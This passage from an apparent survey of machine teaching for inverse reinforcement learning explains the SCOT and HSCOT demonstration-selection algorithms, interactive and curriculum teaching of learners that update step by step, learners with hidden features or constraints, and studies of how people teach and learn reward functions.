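Sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. If a robot has learned only the sign of each weight, one random vector in 256 matches those signs with eight features, but only about one in a million does with twenty. A million samples would then leave roughly one vector, too few to determine which further demonstrations are useful. Computing the volume exactly is not a practical alternative, because it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable.

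### Covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (SCOT), chooses demonstrations without measuring volume. The behavioural equivalence class has a finite number of boundaries, so the teacher only needs demonstrations that together produce every boundary. This is the *set cover problem* of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are the boundary constraints, and each possible demonstration provides a set of them.

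The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and the expected feature counts for each action in each state.
2. Write down every half-space constraint that the policy implies.
3. Remove the redundant ones. A constraint is redundant if the others already guarantee it, which a linear program can check.
4. Generate a route from each possible starting state and list the constraints it produces.
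5. Choose the route that covers the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until none are left.

On the six-cell grid, the third step removes w_grey ≤ w_white because it follows from the other two constraints, w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ 2.539w_white. The route from the bottom right covers only the first of these. The route from the top right covers both, so the algorithm chooses it and stops.

SCOT doesn't need a threshold, because it stops when the demonstrations cover every constraint on the list. A tie adds two opposite constraints to the list, but SCOT still has to cover the others before it stops. It also needs little computation, because it solves one planning problem at the start and never runs IRL. For continuous spaces, Brown and Niekum suggest sampling a representative set of starting states, which makes the list of constraints approximate.

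They compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features and a discount factor of 0.95. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state. They changed the volume method to stop when no new demonstration would reduce the estimate, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain its results. A Bayesian IRL learner then inferred the reward from each method's demonstrations.

| Method | Demonstrated actions | Regret | States with a wrong action | Time to choose |
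|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 s |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
| Random | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |

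The volume method chooses too few demonstrations. With ten million samples it runs for almost three hours, and the robot still takes a wrong action in nearly a fifth of the states. SCOT takes about a second and leaves almost no regret. Without the step that removes redundant constraints, SCOT selects almost four times as many demonstrations, with no improvement in the results.

The random demonstrations do surprisingly well. Their regret is far lower than the volume method's because there are more of them. SCOT reduces regret further with about the same number, and the share of wrong actions falls from 10.1% to 0.7%, but most of those wrong actions evidently add little regret. Much of SCOT's advantage over the volume method therefore comes from stopping at a better point. Careful selection probably matters more on maps like Cakmak and Lopes's, where a few places reveal most of what there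 is to learn.

Brown and Niekum also ran a test on a 6×6 grid in which they increased the number of features. SCOT chose more demonstrations as they added features. With ten or more features, the volume method consistently chose too few, and the number it chose levelled off and even fell slightly. The teacher's policy in this test allowed only one action per state, so ties between actions can't have caused this.

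### How close greedy choice comes to the best set

According to Brown and Niekum, SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the machine teaching problem. That factor is easy to misread. It applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed, and it means that greedy choice covers at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of that size would. But SCOT keeps going until it has covered everything, so what matters is how many extra demonstrations it uses. The standard result for greedy set cover is that it needs at most

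1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

times as many sets as the best solution, where m is the largest number of items that any one set covers. If no demonstration covers more than ten constraints, the factor is about 2.9. So the guarantee allows SCOT to use nearly three times as many demonstrations as necessary, although it still covers the whole list.

There is probably no efficient algorithm that always finds the smallest set. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies a closely related learner, which copies the teacher's policy directly instead of inferring a reward. This learner scores each action with a weighted sum of features and takes the one with the highest score. The paper proves that finding the smallest teaching set for it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly on every problem. The later version, *On the Complexity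 of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2024), states this result for problems with more than two actions. With greedy set cover, the number of extra demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. In one family of test problems where the smallest set is known, the greedy method always found a set of that size.

One of their examples shows how small a teaching set can be. A board has six slots, and each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges and, if several are equally good, the one farthest to the right. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards. The learner knows that only the slot number and the number of edges matter. The teacher needs two boards:

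- On the first, the best diamond is in slot 1, and one with a single edge fewer is in slot 6. Taking the one in slot 1 shows that one edge is worth more than five slots, or w_edge > 5w_slot.
- On the second, two diamonds tie for the most edges. Taking the one on the right shows that w_slot > 0.

Any weights that satisfy both inequalities produce the right choice on every board. The inequalities are strict, so they exclude the edges of the region, where ties could lead the learner to make the wrong choice.

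Brown and Niekum's proof covers learners that use Bayesian IRL, maximum-likelihood IRL or policy matching. It assumes that the demonstrations are error-free and that the learner treats them as such, which corresponds to letting β in the noisy model go to infinity. A learner that allows for mistakes never completely rules out a weight, so SCOT's list is only a guide to what is informative for it. SCOT also requires the true weights as input, so a robot can't use it to choose its own questions, but Brown and Niekum use it as a benchmark for robots that do.

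### Comparisons, corrections and stops

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback a teacher can give. In a *comparison*, the teacher says which of two routes is better. In a *correction*, she improves a route the robot has taken, keeping the same starting point. In an *emergency stop*, she halts the robot partway, which implies that standing still is better than going on.

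If the teacher never errs, each of these also gives a half-space constraint. Write Φ(ξ) for the discounted feature counts of a route ξ. When she prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻,

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

The feasible region can therefore combine constraints from all four kinds of feedback. Larian and colleagues call the result a *generalized* behavioural equivalence class.

They measured how quickly each kind of feedback shrinks the region on one small grid with two features. For budgets of 1 to 20 pieces, they drew 100 random sets of each kind and averaged the share of possible weights that remained. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and a single one reduced it to a narrow wedge. Comparisons were much weaker at first but had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 pieces. The regions left by corrections and emergency stops soon levelled off at much larger sizes.

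Demonstrations do well because each one contains many choices, while a single piece of any other type of feedback gives just one inequality. This also makes the budget a slightly unfair measure of effort, since carrying a cup across the room and pointing at the better of two routes each count as one piece of feedback.

With unlimited feedback the order changes. Larian and colleagues prove that complete comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than complete demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, as long as the environment isn't so simple that the kinds of feedback become equivalent. A demonstration only shows that the best route from some starting point beats the alternatives, whereas comparisons can also rank two bad routes. In the coffee example, with bare floor fixed at −1, the trip round the rug showed only that the rug weight is −2 or lower. Now ask her to compare the short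 route over the rug, worth −10, with two pointless detours:

- She prefers a detour of eight bare squares to the short route, so the rug weight is −3 or lower.
- She prefers the short route to a detour of twelve bare squares, so the rug weight is −5 or higher.

Two comparisons between routes she would never take have put the rug weight between −5 and −3.

Corrections can also rank bad routes, but only when both routes start in the same place. If there is just one starting point, corrections can reveal as much as comparisons. An emergency stop is more limited, because it only involves features that occur along the route the robot was taking.

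Comparisons are proven to overtake demonstrations in the limit, but in the experiment they approached demonstrations without passing them, even at 20 pieces of feedback. The extra precision helps when the robot moves to a different environment. It adds nothing in the environment where the teaching took place, because any weights inside the behavioural equivalence class already lead to optimal behaviour there.

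### What one environment can never reveal

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal all of the woman's preferences. Suppose every route through her kitchen crosses exactly one door sill. The sill adds the same penalty to every route, so it cancels out of every comparison, and the robot can't learn whether she minds it a little or a lot. It could then make a serious mistake in a house where some routes cross two sills and others none.

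Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for two environments that share the same features and the same true weights w*. Take all the differences in feature counts between possible routes in the first environment, and all the directions one can reach by adding and scaling them. If the second environment has a difference that lies outside these directions, there is a wrong reward that fits all possible feedback in the first environment but conflicts with feedback in the second. The proof constructs it. Let u be a direction at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to all those in the second, and let

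w̃ = w* + εu

where ε here is just a number. In the first environment, u contributes nothing to any comparison, so w̃ ranks all the routes exactly as w* does. In the second environment it does contribute, and if ε is large enough (and u has the right sign), w̃ gets at least one comparison wrong.

This result goes beyond what Cao and colleagues showed about watching optimal behaviour, because it also covers comparisons between routes that no competent teacher would take. It depends on choosing a second environment that adds a new direction, because more feedback alone can't supply one.

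Environments also vary in how much their optimal routes reveal. Larian and colleagues drew 200 layouts of a six-cell grid with two kinds of cell and worked out what a robot would learn from all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge, while others left a wide one. In their main example, the region of weights left by one layout lies entirely inside the region left by another. A robot taught in the first layout would therefore also behave well in the second, but the reverse might not hold.

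### Choosing environments first

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to a collection of environments. Their algorithm, *Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (HSCOT), first lists every distinct constraint that any available feedback in any training environment could produce. It then makes two rounds of greedy choices.

In the first round, the algorithm chooses environments. Suppose feedback in a kitchen could produce constraints 1 to 4, feedback in a hall 3 to 5, and feedback in a garden 5 and 6. The algorithm takes the kitchen first because it covers the most constraints. The hall would then add only constraint 5, while the garden would add 5 and 6, so the algorithm takes the garden and leaves out the hall. In the second round, it chooses individual pieces of feedback from the kitchen and the garden until they cover all six constraints. Environments are chosen first because the goal is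 to use as few of them as possible, and only then to use as little feedback as possible.

The researchers tested HSCOT in two kinds of simulated world, a plain 6×6 grid and a grid with lava. For each kind, they generated 50 environments with the same true reward but different layouts, and held 10 out of the teaching. The lava world has four features, with weights of −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing in lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step. They repeated the procedure 10 times, with new environments and new feedback each time. They compared HSCOT with a *uniform* teacher, which picks feedback at random from all the training environments with the same total budget. With both teachers, the learner used max-margin IRL, which looks for weights that make the preferred behaviour score as far above the alternatives as possible.

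HSCOT's regret on the held-out environments was zero for all four kinds of feedback in the plain grid and close to zero in the lava world. The uniform teacher's regret was higher in every case. HSCOT also covered all the constraints on its list, while the uniform teacher covered only a small fraction. The table gives the average number of environments each teacher used.

| Feedback | Plain grid, HSCOT | Plain grid, uniform | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, uniform |
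|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The uniform teacher always used slightly more environments than HSCOT and still taught less. How well a teacher teaches therefore depends on which environments it uses and what feedback it gives there, not on variety alone.

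The coverage figures are harder to interpret. The list leaves out duplicates, but by Larian and colleagues' definition it can include redundant constraints, those that follow from others, which SCOT removes. A teacher can miss many redundant constraints without leaving the robot less certain. Full coverage also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the available feedback may not contain enough information. In one set of 50 lava environments, HSCOT left no regret with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, but an average regret of 0.188 with emergency stops.

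The lava world also shows that the theoretical ranking of feedback may not hold for a particular teacher. When feedback was selected at random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, and lava matters most in this reward. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons were uninformative.

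The experiment compared the algorithm only with a uniform teacher, so we can't tell how much the two-round design contributes. A greedy algorithm that chose from all the feedback in all the environments at once might have done just as well. Running SCOT in the best environment alone would have shown how much the extra environments add. The held-out environments also came from the same generator as the training ones, so the low regret is evidence only about new layouts similar to those in training.

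The teacher in these tests knew the true weights and how every training environment worked, and it made no mistakes in its feedback. Larian and colleagues name noisy human feedback and continuous spaces as the next steps. The teacher and learner were also given the same features. If the robot couldn't distinguish rug from bare floor, the constraints on the teacher's list would no longer describe what the robot learns.

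## How should the teacher adapt to a learner that sees or learns differently?

SCOT picks demonstrations for a learner that draws every possible inference from each one, remembers them all, and describes the world with the same features as the teacher. A fixed set computed in advance is enough for such a learner. A real robot may take in only part of a lesson, lack a sensor it needs, or be unable to do what the teacher shows it. It can then behave badly even if the set contains all the necessary information, and a teacher who never checks what the robot has learned won't notice.

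### Learning in small steps

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a robot that receives one demonstration at a time and adjusts its weights a little after each. Before every demonstration, the teacher looks at the robot's current policy. The robot's update rule is

w_{t+1} = Π[w_t + α(μ_demo − μ_robot)]

Here μ_demo is the demonstration's feature counts, μ_robot is the counts the robot would expect to collect from the same starting point, and α is the step size. Π pulls the weights back if they leave a ball of fixed size. A feature gains weight if the teacher collects more of it than the robot would, and loses weight if she collects less.

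Suppose the robot in the coffee example starts with a weight of −1 for both bare floor and rug, chooses between the two routes with the noisy model at β = 1, and has α = 0.1. At first, it goes round the rug with probability 0.12. One demonstration of the way round raises this to 0.44, a second to 0.71 and a third to 0.81. An ideal learner would learn nothing from the second and third. This robot needs them, but each demonstration has less effect than the last because the robot's counts are getting closer to the teacher's.

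Kamalaruban and colleagues first consider a teacher that knows everything about the robot, including its weights and its update rule. This teacher chooses the demonstration that will bring the next weights closest to the target w*. With g = μ_robot − μ_demo, and leaving Π aside, it minimises

α²‖g‖² − 2α(w_t − w*)·g

The first term penalises demonstrations that push the weights too far, and the second favours those that push them towards the target. The teacher can only choose starting points and routes that its own optimal policy would produce, so it can't invent a route with ideal feature counts.

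If this teacher accepts a regret of ε, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), so each halving of the regret takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. But the conditions are demanding. Some setting of the robot's weights must bring it within ε/2 of the teacher's performance, and the teacher must know that setting. At every step, the teacher must also have a demonstration that moves the weights almost straight towards the target. The deviation the theorem allows shrinks with the fourth power of ε, so halving the regret requires demonstrations sixteen times more accurate. A teacher with a limited supply of routes will eventually have none that are accurate enough.

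### Teaching a simulated driver

A teacher rarely knows how a robot updates its weights, so Kamalaruban and colleagues also designed a *black-box* teacher that only tests what the robot does. After every five demonstrations, it has the robot drive five times from each starting point. It then shows the demonstration whose total reward differs most from what the robot would collect from the same start.

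They tested both teachers in a driving simulator with 40 lanes of eight types. The true reward gives −10 for hitting a pedestrian, −5 for a car, −1 for a stone, −0.5 for grass and −1 for using a lane reserved for cars with several occupants. The robot already knew how to avoid cars and stones but still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and the reserved lane.

Averaged over ten runs, the fully informed teacher brought the weights to the target fastest. The black-box teacher was slower but still much faster than one that picked demonstrations at random. On roads with a reserved lane, the black-box teacher reduced regret faster than the fully informed one because it targets the largest loss of reward rather than the largest error in the weights.

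The black-box teacher mostly chose lanes with hazards that were new to the robot, and its choices changed when the robot started with different skills. But it tended to show the same type of lane five times in a row, because it didn't find out until the next round of tests whether the robot had already learned the lesson.

In another version of the task, the black-box teacher did worse overall than the random teacher. The reserved lane was worth +1, or −5 if police were present, and a linear reward with one weight for the lane and one for police can't represent this combination. The robot made no progress on these lanes, so the gap in reward stayed largest there and the teacher kept showing them. When the researchers gave the robot a reward function with squared terms, which can represent the combination, the black-box teacher was again much faster than the random one.

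### Hard for the robot, easy for the teacher

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, found a simpler rule for ordering demonstrations. They define the *difficulty* of a demonstration ξ for a policy π as

Ψ(ξ) = 1 / Π_t π(a_t | s_t)

where Π_t means multiplying over all the steps. A route that the policy would almost certainly take has a difficulty close to 1, and an unlikely route has a high difficulty. The teacher shows the demonstration with the largest ratio of the robot's difficulty to its own.

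If the robot would go round the rug with probability 0.12 and the teacher with probability 0.98, the ratio of the teacher's probability to the robot's is about 8. Another route might be even harder for the robot, with a probability of 0.05. But if the teacher would take that route only one time in ten, its ratio is just 2, because it isn't typical of what the teacher wants. This rule favors examples that the robot currently finds hard and the teacher finds easy, whereas a curriculum usually goes from easy to hard.

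To do this, the teacher needs to know the robot's policy but not its update rule. For a robot that uses a maximum entropy form of IRL, Yengera and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the error in the weights shrinks by a constant factor with each demonstration. The same method of choosing demonstrations works for a robot that copies the teacher's policy directly. A robot with no teacher can also use it to put a set of demonstrations in order, if someone supplies a measure of each task's difficulty. In simulated navigation tasks, this sped up learning.

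Both of these methods assume that the teacher can observe the robot thoroughly. In the driving simulator, five tests from each of 40 starting points add up to 200 drives for every five demonstrations. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allowed the teacher to see only one drive per demonstration. Their teacher does three things in each round:

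1. It chooses where the robot should start its drive. For each starting point, it estimates how wrong its current picture of the robot could plausibly be, and it picks the point where this error is largest.
2. It runs IRL on the drive to work out what the robot now believes about the reward.
3. It uses the difficulty ratio to choose a demonstration.

In the second step, stationarity is a problem for the teacher too, because the robot changes after every lesson and its earlier drives came from weights it no longer has. Zayanov and colleagues therefore infer the robot's current weights from the latest drive alone, starting from the previous estimate. They use older drives when choosing a starting point, but count each one 0.4 times as much as the one after it.

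The table shows how many rounds each teacher needed to reduce the robot's regret to each of three levels, averaged over 16 runs in nearly the same driving simulator.

| Teacher | Regret 2 | Regret 1 | Regret 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard methods, which assume a fixed robot | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Adapted methods, random starting points | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Adapted methods, chosen starting points | 8 | 19 | 46 |
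| Teacher knows the robot's policy exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |

A teacher with an outdated estimate of what the robot knew did worse than one that picked examples at random. The teacher's estimate can also become outdated when several people teach the same robot. Choosing the starting points helped most early on, but it saved only three rounds out of 49 in reaching the lowest level of regret. Nearly all of the gain over random teaching therefore came from watching the robot and updating the estimate properly. The count of rounds also leaves out the effort of the extra drives, which the random teacher doesn't need.

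Zayanov and colleagues left SCOT out of the comparison, saying that Yengera and colleagues had already found it no better than random demonstrations in this simulator. By contrast, SCOT came close to zero regret on Brown and Niekum's grids. It produces a small, unordered set of demonstrations, which suits a learner that can process the whole set at once but not one that updates a little after each demonstration.

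### A robot that can't see the rug

More practice can't help a robot that lacks a feature it needs. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe what such a robot can see with a matrix A, which they call its *worldview*. Where the teacher sees the features φ(s), the robot sees only Aφ(s). The *teaching risk* is

ρ(A; w*) = max of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

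with w* scaled to length 1. The condition Av = 0 picks out the differences between situations that the robot can't see. The risk is therefore the length of the part of w* that is hidden from the robot. It is 0 if nothing that matters is hidden and 1 if everything is.

Suppose the coffee robot can't tell rug from bare floor and only counts squares, so A = (1 1). The difference it can't see is a swap of bare squares for rug squares, which is the direction (1, −1)/√2. The true weights (−1, −4), scaled to length 1, are (−1, −4)/√17. The risk is then

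ρ = (−1 + 4)/√34 ≈ 0.51

If the true weights were equal, the risk would be 0, and the robot's blindness wouldn't matter.

No demonstration can solve this problem. When the woman goes round the rug, the robot sees her cross six squares when four would have been enough. If squares have a negative value, she should have taken the shorter route, and if they have a positive value, she should have wandered for longer. Under a technical assumption about the set of possible policies, Haug and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the risk is above zero, the best policy looks suboptimal under every reward the robot can represent, except one that values everything equally.

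A robot that simply matches what it sees might choose another route of six squares, four of them rug. This costs 18 instead of 6. If the robot matches the teacher's counts perfectly in its own view, the difference in true reward is at most

ρ · ‖μ_teacher − μ_robot‖

with the weights scaled to length 1. In the original units, this bound is 4.12 × 0.51 × 5.66 ≈ 12, which is exactly what the robot loses here.

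The teacher therefore has to teach the feature before the goal, for instance by adding a sensor that detects rugs. This adds a row to A and brings the risk down to 0. The same walk round the rug, which taught the robot nothing before, now shows it that rug is worse than bare floor. (For a human learner, adding a feature could mean pointing out something that they hadn't thought to consider.)

If the teacher can't add the feature, a less ambitious demonstration may be safer. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The robot must move left or right at every step, and it can recognise only the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right end and alternate between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. To the robot, this looks the same as going to the left end and alternating there, which earns −0.75. If the teacher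 instead demonstrates alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, the demonstration earns only 0.25 per step, but the worst the robot can earn by misreading it is −0.25.

In most tasks, the teacher could add many features. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks the one that lowers the teaching risk most, then gives demonstrations. They tested it 100 times on 20×20 grids with 100 true features. The teacher could add features from a set of 70 randomly generated ones, and the robot started with a random worldview. The algorithm consistently beat adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a teacher that simulated the robot's learning for every candidate feature, but that teacher took far longer and had to know the robot's learning algorithm.

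The robots often performed well even when the risk was fairly high, so the risk is a conservative measure. The teacher also has to know A to calculate it, and a person may have no idea what her robot can't see. The driving experiment suggests that one warning sign is a robot that keeps failing at the same task however often the teacher demonstrates it.

### A robot that can't do what it is shown

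A robot may see everything and still be unable to copy the teacher, for example because it isn't allowed near the stove. In *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues reverse the roles in their example, where a robot teaching cooking demonstrates roast chicken to a vegetarian. The learner they model tries to match the teacher's feature counts as closely as its own constraints allow.

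In their main example, a robot collects stars worth 1 and pluses worth 0.9. Objects reappear as soon as it collects them, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But this robot must avoid certain green cells, including one near the star. Suppose the teacher collects 10 stars and no pluses, written (10, 0), while the robot can collect at most 1 star and at most 10 objects in total. The closest the robot can get is (1, 0), for a reward of 1. It has no reason to collect pluses, because the teacher collected none. If the teacher had demonstrated (1, 9), the robot could have matched it exactly, for a reward of 9.1.

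The general formula for the gain from taking the constraints into account is

max over μ in Ω of w*·μ − w*·Proj(μ*)

Ω is the set of feature counts the robot can achieve, μ* stands for the feature counts of the unconstrained best policy, and Proj(μ*) is the point in Ω closest to μ*. The gain is never negative, and in the example it is 9.1 − 1 = 8.1.

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on ten random 10×10 grids with stars, pluses and dots worth 0.2. They used five simulated learners, each with more kinds of cell to avoid than the one before. The learners treated these constraints as strong preferences, not absolute limits. The table gives the average reward each learner collected after teaching.

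| Learner | Teacher ignores constraints | Teacher allows for constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Avoids cells close to stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also avoids some cells near pluses | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Avoids more cells near pluses | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Avoids the most cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The second learner's score of 7.20 is nine tenths of 8.00, which is what it would get by collecting pluses instead of stars. The ordinary teacher never demonstrated pluses, so with that teacher the second learner scored almost nothing. The near-zero scores are partly due to the experiment's design, which always placed the cells the learner had to avoid close to the most valuable objects. A constraint that rarely affected the best route would lower scores much less.

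If the teacher doesn't know the robot's constraints and gets no feedback, it can generally do no better than ignore them. With feedback, it can learn them by watching what the robot does after each lesson. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In the first, the teacher keeps a set of everything the robot might be able to do and removes part of it whenever the robot falls short. In the second, the teacher demonstrates something slightly better than the robot's last attempt, which improves the robot's reward in every round as long as the teacher can find such a demonstration. In simulation, both methods performed nearly as well as a teacher that knew the constraints from the start.

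### When the robot teaches a person

When the learner is a person, the teacher can't look up the learning algorithm. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reversed the usual roles and had a simulated robot teach its goals to 162 people online. The participants watched the robot perform well in three simple grid games, such as delivering a package while avoiding mud. Plain coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that participants couldn't guess their values. The participants then had to find the best route in six new layouts of each game.

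The size of the feasible region predicted well which questions people find hard. If many different weights lead to the same best route, someone with only a rough idea of the robot's goals can still find it, but if few do, they need to know the weights quite precisely. Participants found the best route in 89% of the tests that were easy by this measure, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

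The region did not predict well what people learn from. In the first of two studies, with 54 participants, people who saw SCOT's demonstrations got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for medium-information demonstrations and 67% for low-information ones. These differences weren't statistically significant, but if people learned as IRL assumes, SCOT's demonstrations should have led to clearly higher scores. Participants also tended to rate demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained. Lee and colleagues suggest that two or three demonstrations were too few, since people benefit from examples that an ideal learner would find redundant.

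In the second study, 108 participants saw five demonstrations per game. Some saw them in order of increasing difficulty, some in the reverse order, and some saw only difficult ones. The order made no difference overall. On the hard tests, people who had seen only difficult demonstrations did better than those whose demonstrations had increased in difficulty (46% against 34%).

Presentation had a clearer effect. Participants who saw uncluttered scenes that changed little from one demonstration to the next got 45% of the hard tests right. Their scenes made it easier to see why the robot changed its route. Those who saw cluttered, dissimilar scenes got 31%. The constraints on the weights don't capture this difference in presentation. Still, no group averaged above 50% on the hard tests, although the five demonstrations contained everything an ideal learner would need.

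One reason may be that not all participants learned as IRL does. Many described weighing costs in a similar way, but others said they had memorised the robot's movements and tried to copy them. A person who copies won't know what to do in a new layout, however informative the demonstrations were. The constraints may also have been calculated too narrowly, by comparing the robot's route only with routes that differ from it by a single wrong step. People may have quite different alternatives in mind.

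*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes later work by the same group that models a person's beliefs as a set of possible weights. A demonstration makes the weights that contradict it less likely without ruling them out, since the person may have missed the point. Tests then show what the person has learned. According to the same thesis, a revised lesson order and feedback on test answers both helped people in this later work predict the robot's behaviour.

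The thesis tested whether people learn more from mistakes. All 39 participants saw demonstrations, took tests and got feedback. One group only predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and a third saw a common wrong answer and had to explain and correct it. Thirty participants came back a day or so later for a second test. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between tests and the prediction-only group got slightly worse, which the abstract presents as a sign of better retention. But the differences between groups weren't statistically significant for either correct answers (p = 0.59) or regret (p = 0.23), and the data supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The thesis estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

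The written explanations give some support for modelling people as IRL learners. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, and they did better on the tests than most of the others. But the other groups had only one to four members each, so the comparison is weak. The study could have used its model of beliefs to tailor the lessons to each person, but it gave everyone the same sequence, so it can't show whether tailoring helps.

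## Do people choose informative demonstrations?

A person teaching a robot at home chooses what to show by intuition rather than by solving a set cover problem, and she usually doesn't know how the robot learns. In studies, people who are teaching do well compared with people who are just doing the task, but poorly compared with the best possible teacher.

### A model of showing

The account of intuitive teaching that Ho and colleagues tested has a simple core. The teacher imagines what an observer would conclude from each possible demonstration j, and prefers those that would make the observer believe in the true reward R:

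P_show(j | R) = P_obs(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_obs(R | j′)^α

P_obs(R | j) is a literal learner's belief in R after seeing j. The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours more convincing demonstrations. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always picking the most convincing one.

Suppose an orange tile lies on one of two equally short ways to a goal. The tile is either safe or dangerous, and the observer considers both equally likely. A performer crosses it half the time if it is safe, because it makes no difference to her, and 5% of the time if it is dangerous. The observer's belief that the tile is safe is then

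- after a crossing, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91
- after a detour, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) = 0.34

A teacher with α = 5 who knows that the tile is safe crosses it with probability 0.91⁵ / (0.91⁵ + 0.34⁵), or about 99%. The table gives the same calculation for other teachers.

| Who is walking | Crosses a safe tile | Crosses a dangerous tile |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | 50% | 5% |
| Teacher, α = 0 | 50% | 50% |
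| Teacher, α = 1 | 72.5% | 12% |
| Teacher, α = 5 | 99% | less than 0.01% |

Oddly, in the last column, a teacher with α = 1 crosses a dangerous tile more often than a performer does, because the formula includes only what the observer will believe and leaves out the reward she loses by crossing. But in CIRL, the human's own reward always counts. Ho and colleagues limit this loss indirectly, by letting the teacher consider only routes that are reasonably short and that a performer would take with at least a small probability.

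The model also predicts that teachers will repeat themselves. A literal learner treats every crossing as new evidence, so a second crossing raises its belief that the tile is safe from 0.91 to 0.99. If extra steps carry no penalty, a teacher can therefore benefit from stepping on and off a safe tile several times, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted to reach the goal.

### Showing where the goal is

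Ho and colleagues tested these predictions online in 2016. They recruited 60 people for their first experiment and used data from 59. Participants moved across a small grid with three possible goals, and all of them were told where the reward was. Half earned a bonus for reaching it. The other half earned a bonus based on how well a partner did on the same task. The partner would see their moves but didn't know where the reward was.

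For two of the goals, some routes were clearer than others of the same length. To reach one of them, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first was clearer, because someone heading for a different goal would also start by going right. Averaged over these two goals, participants who were showing took a clearer route in 1.82 out of 3 trials, and performers did so in 1.05. The difference is significant (p < 0.001), even though either route ends at the goal and so reveals its location.

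When the reward was at the third goal, the model predicted no difference between showing and doing, but participants who were showing changed direction repeatedly on more trials (an average of 0.83, against 0.26 for those who were doing). Ho and colleagues suggest that the participants who were showing zigzagged to look as if they were heading straight for the goal.

### Showing which tiles are safe

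The second experiment is closer to teaching a robot a reward function. White tiles were worth 0 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants first played the learner. For each reward function, they explored one grid to find out which colours were dangerous, then used what they had learned on a new grid.

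Then the researchers told them which colours were safe and had them walk to the goal. Performers earned points only for their own walk. Participants who were showing also earned the points that another person would win on a different grid after watching them, so their incentives were much like the human's in CIRL. Of the 60 people recruited, 58 provided complete data.

| Measure | Showing | Performing |
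|---|---|---|
| Times a person returned to an earlier square | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of coloured tiles after stepping on the first one | 0.87 | 0.82 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The difference in returns stands out most, because performers hardly ever retraced their steps. People who were showing went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours, and stayed on safe coloured tiles even when they could have walked on white ones. The watcher would have learned nothing from a white tile, because everyone knew that white was safe.

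The two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80). A NIPS reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues had pointed out that a long route over safe tiles earns exactly as much as a short one, which could explain this result. The experiment therefore shows that people add information when doing so loses them no points, but not that they would give up reward to teach, as the human in the paperclip game does when she makes one of each.

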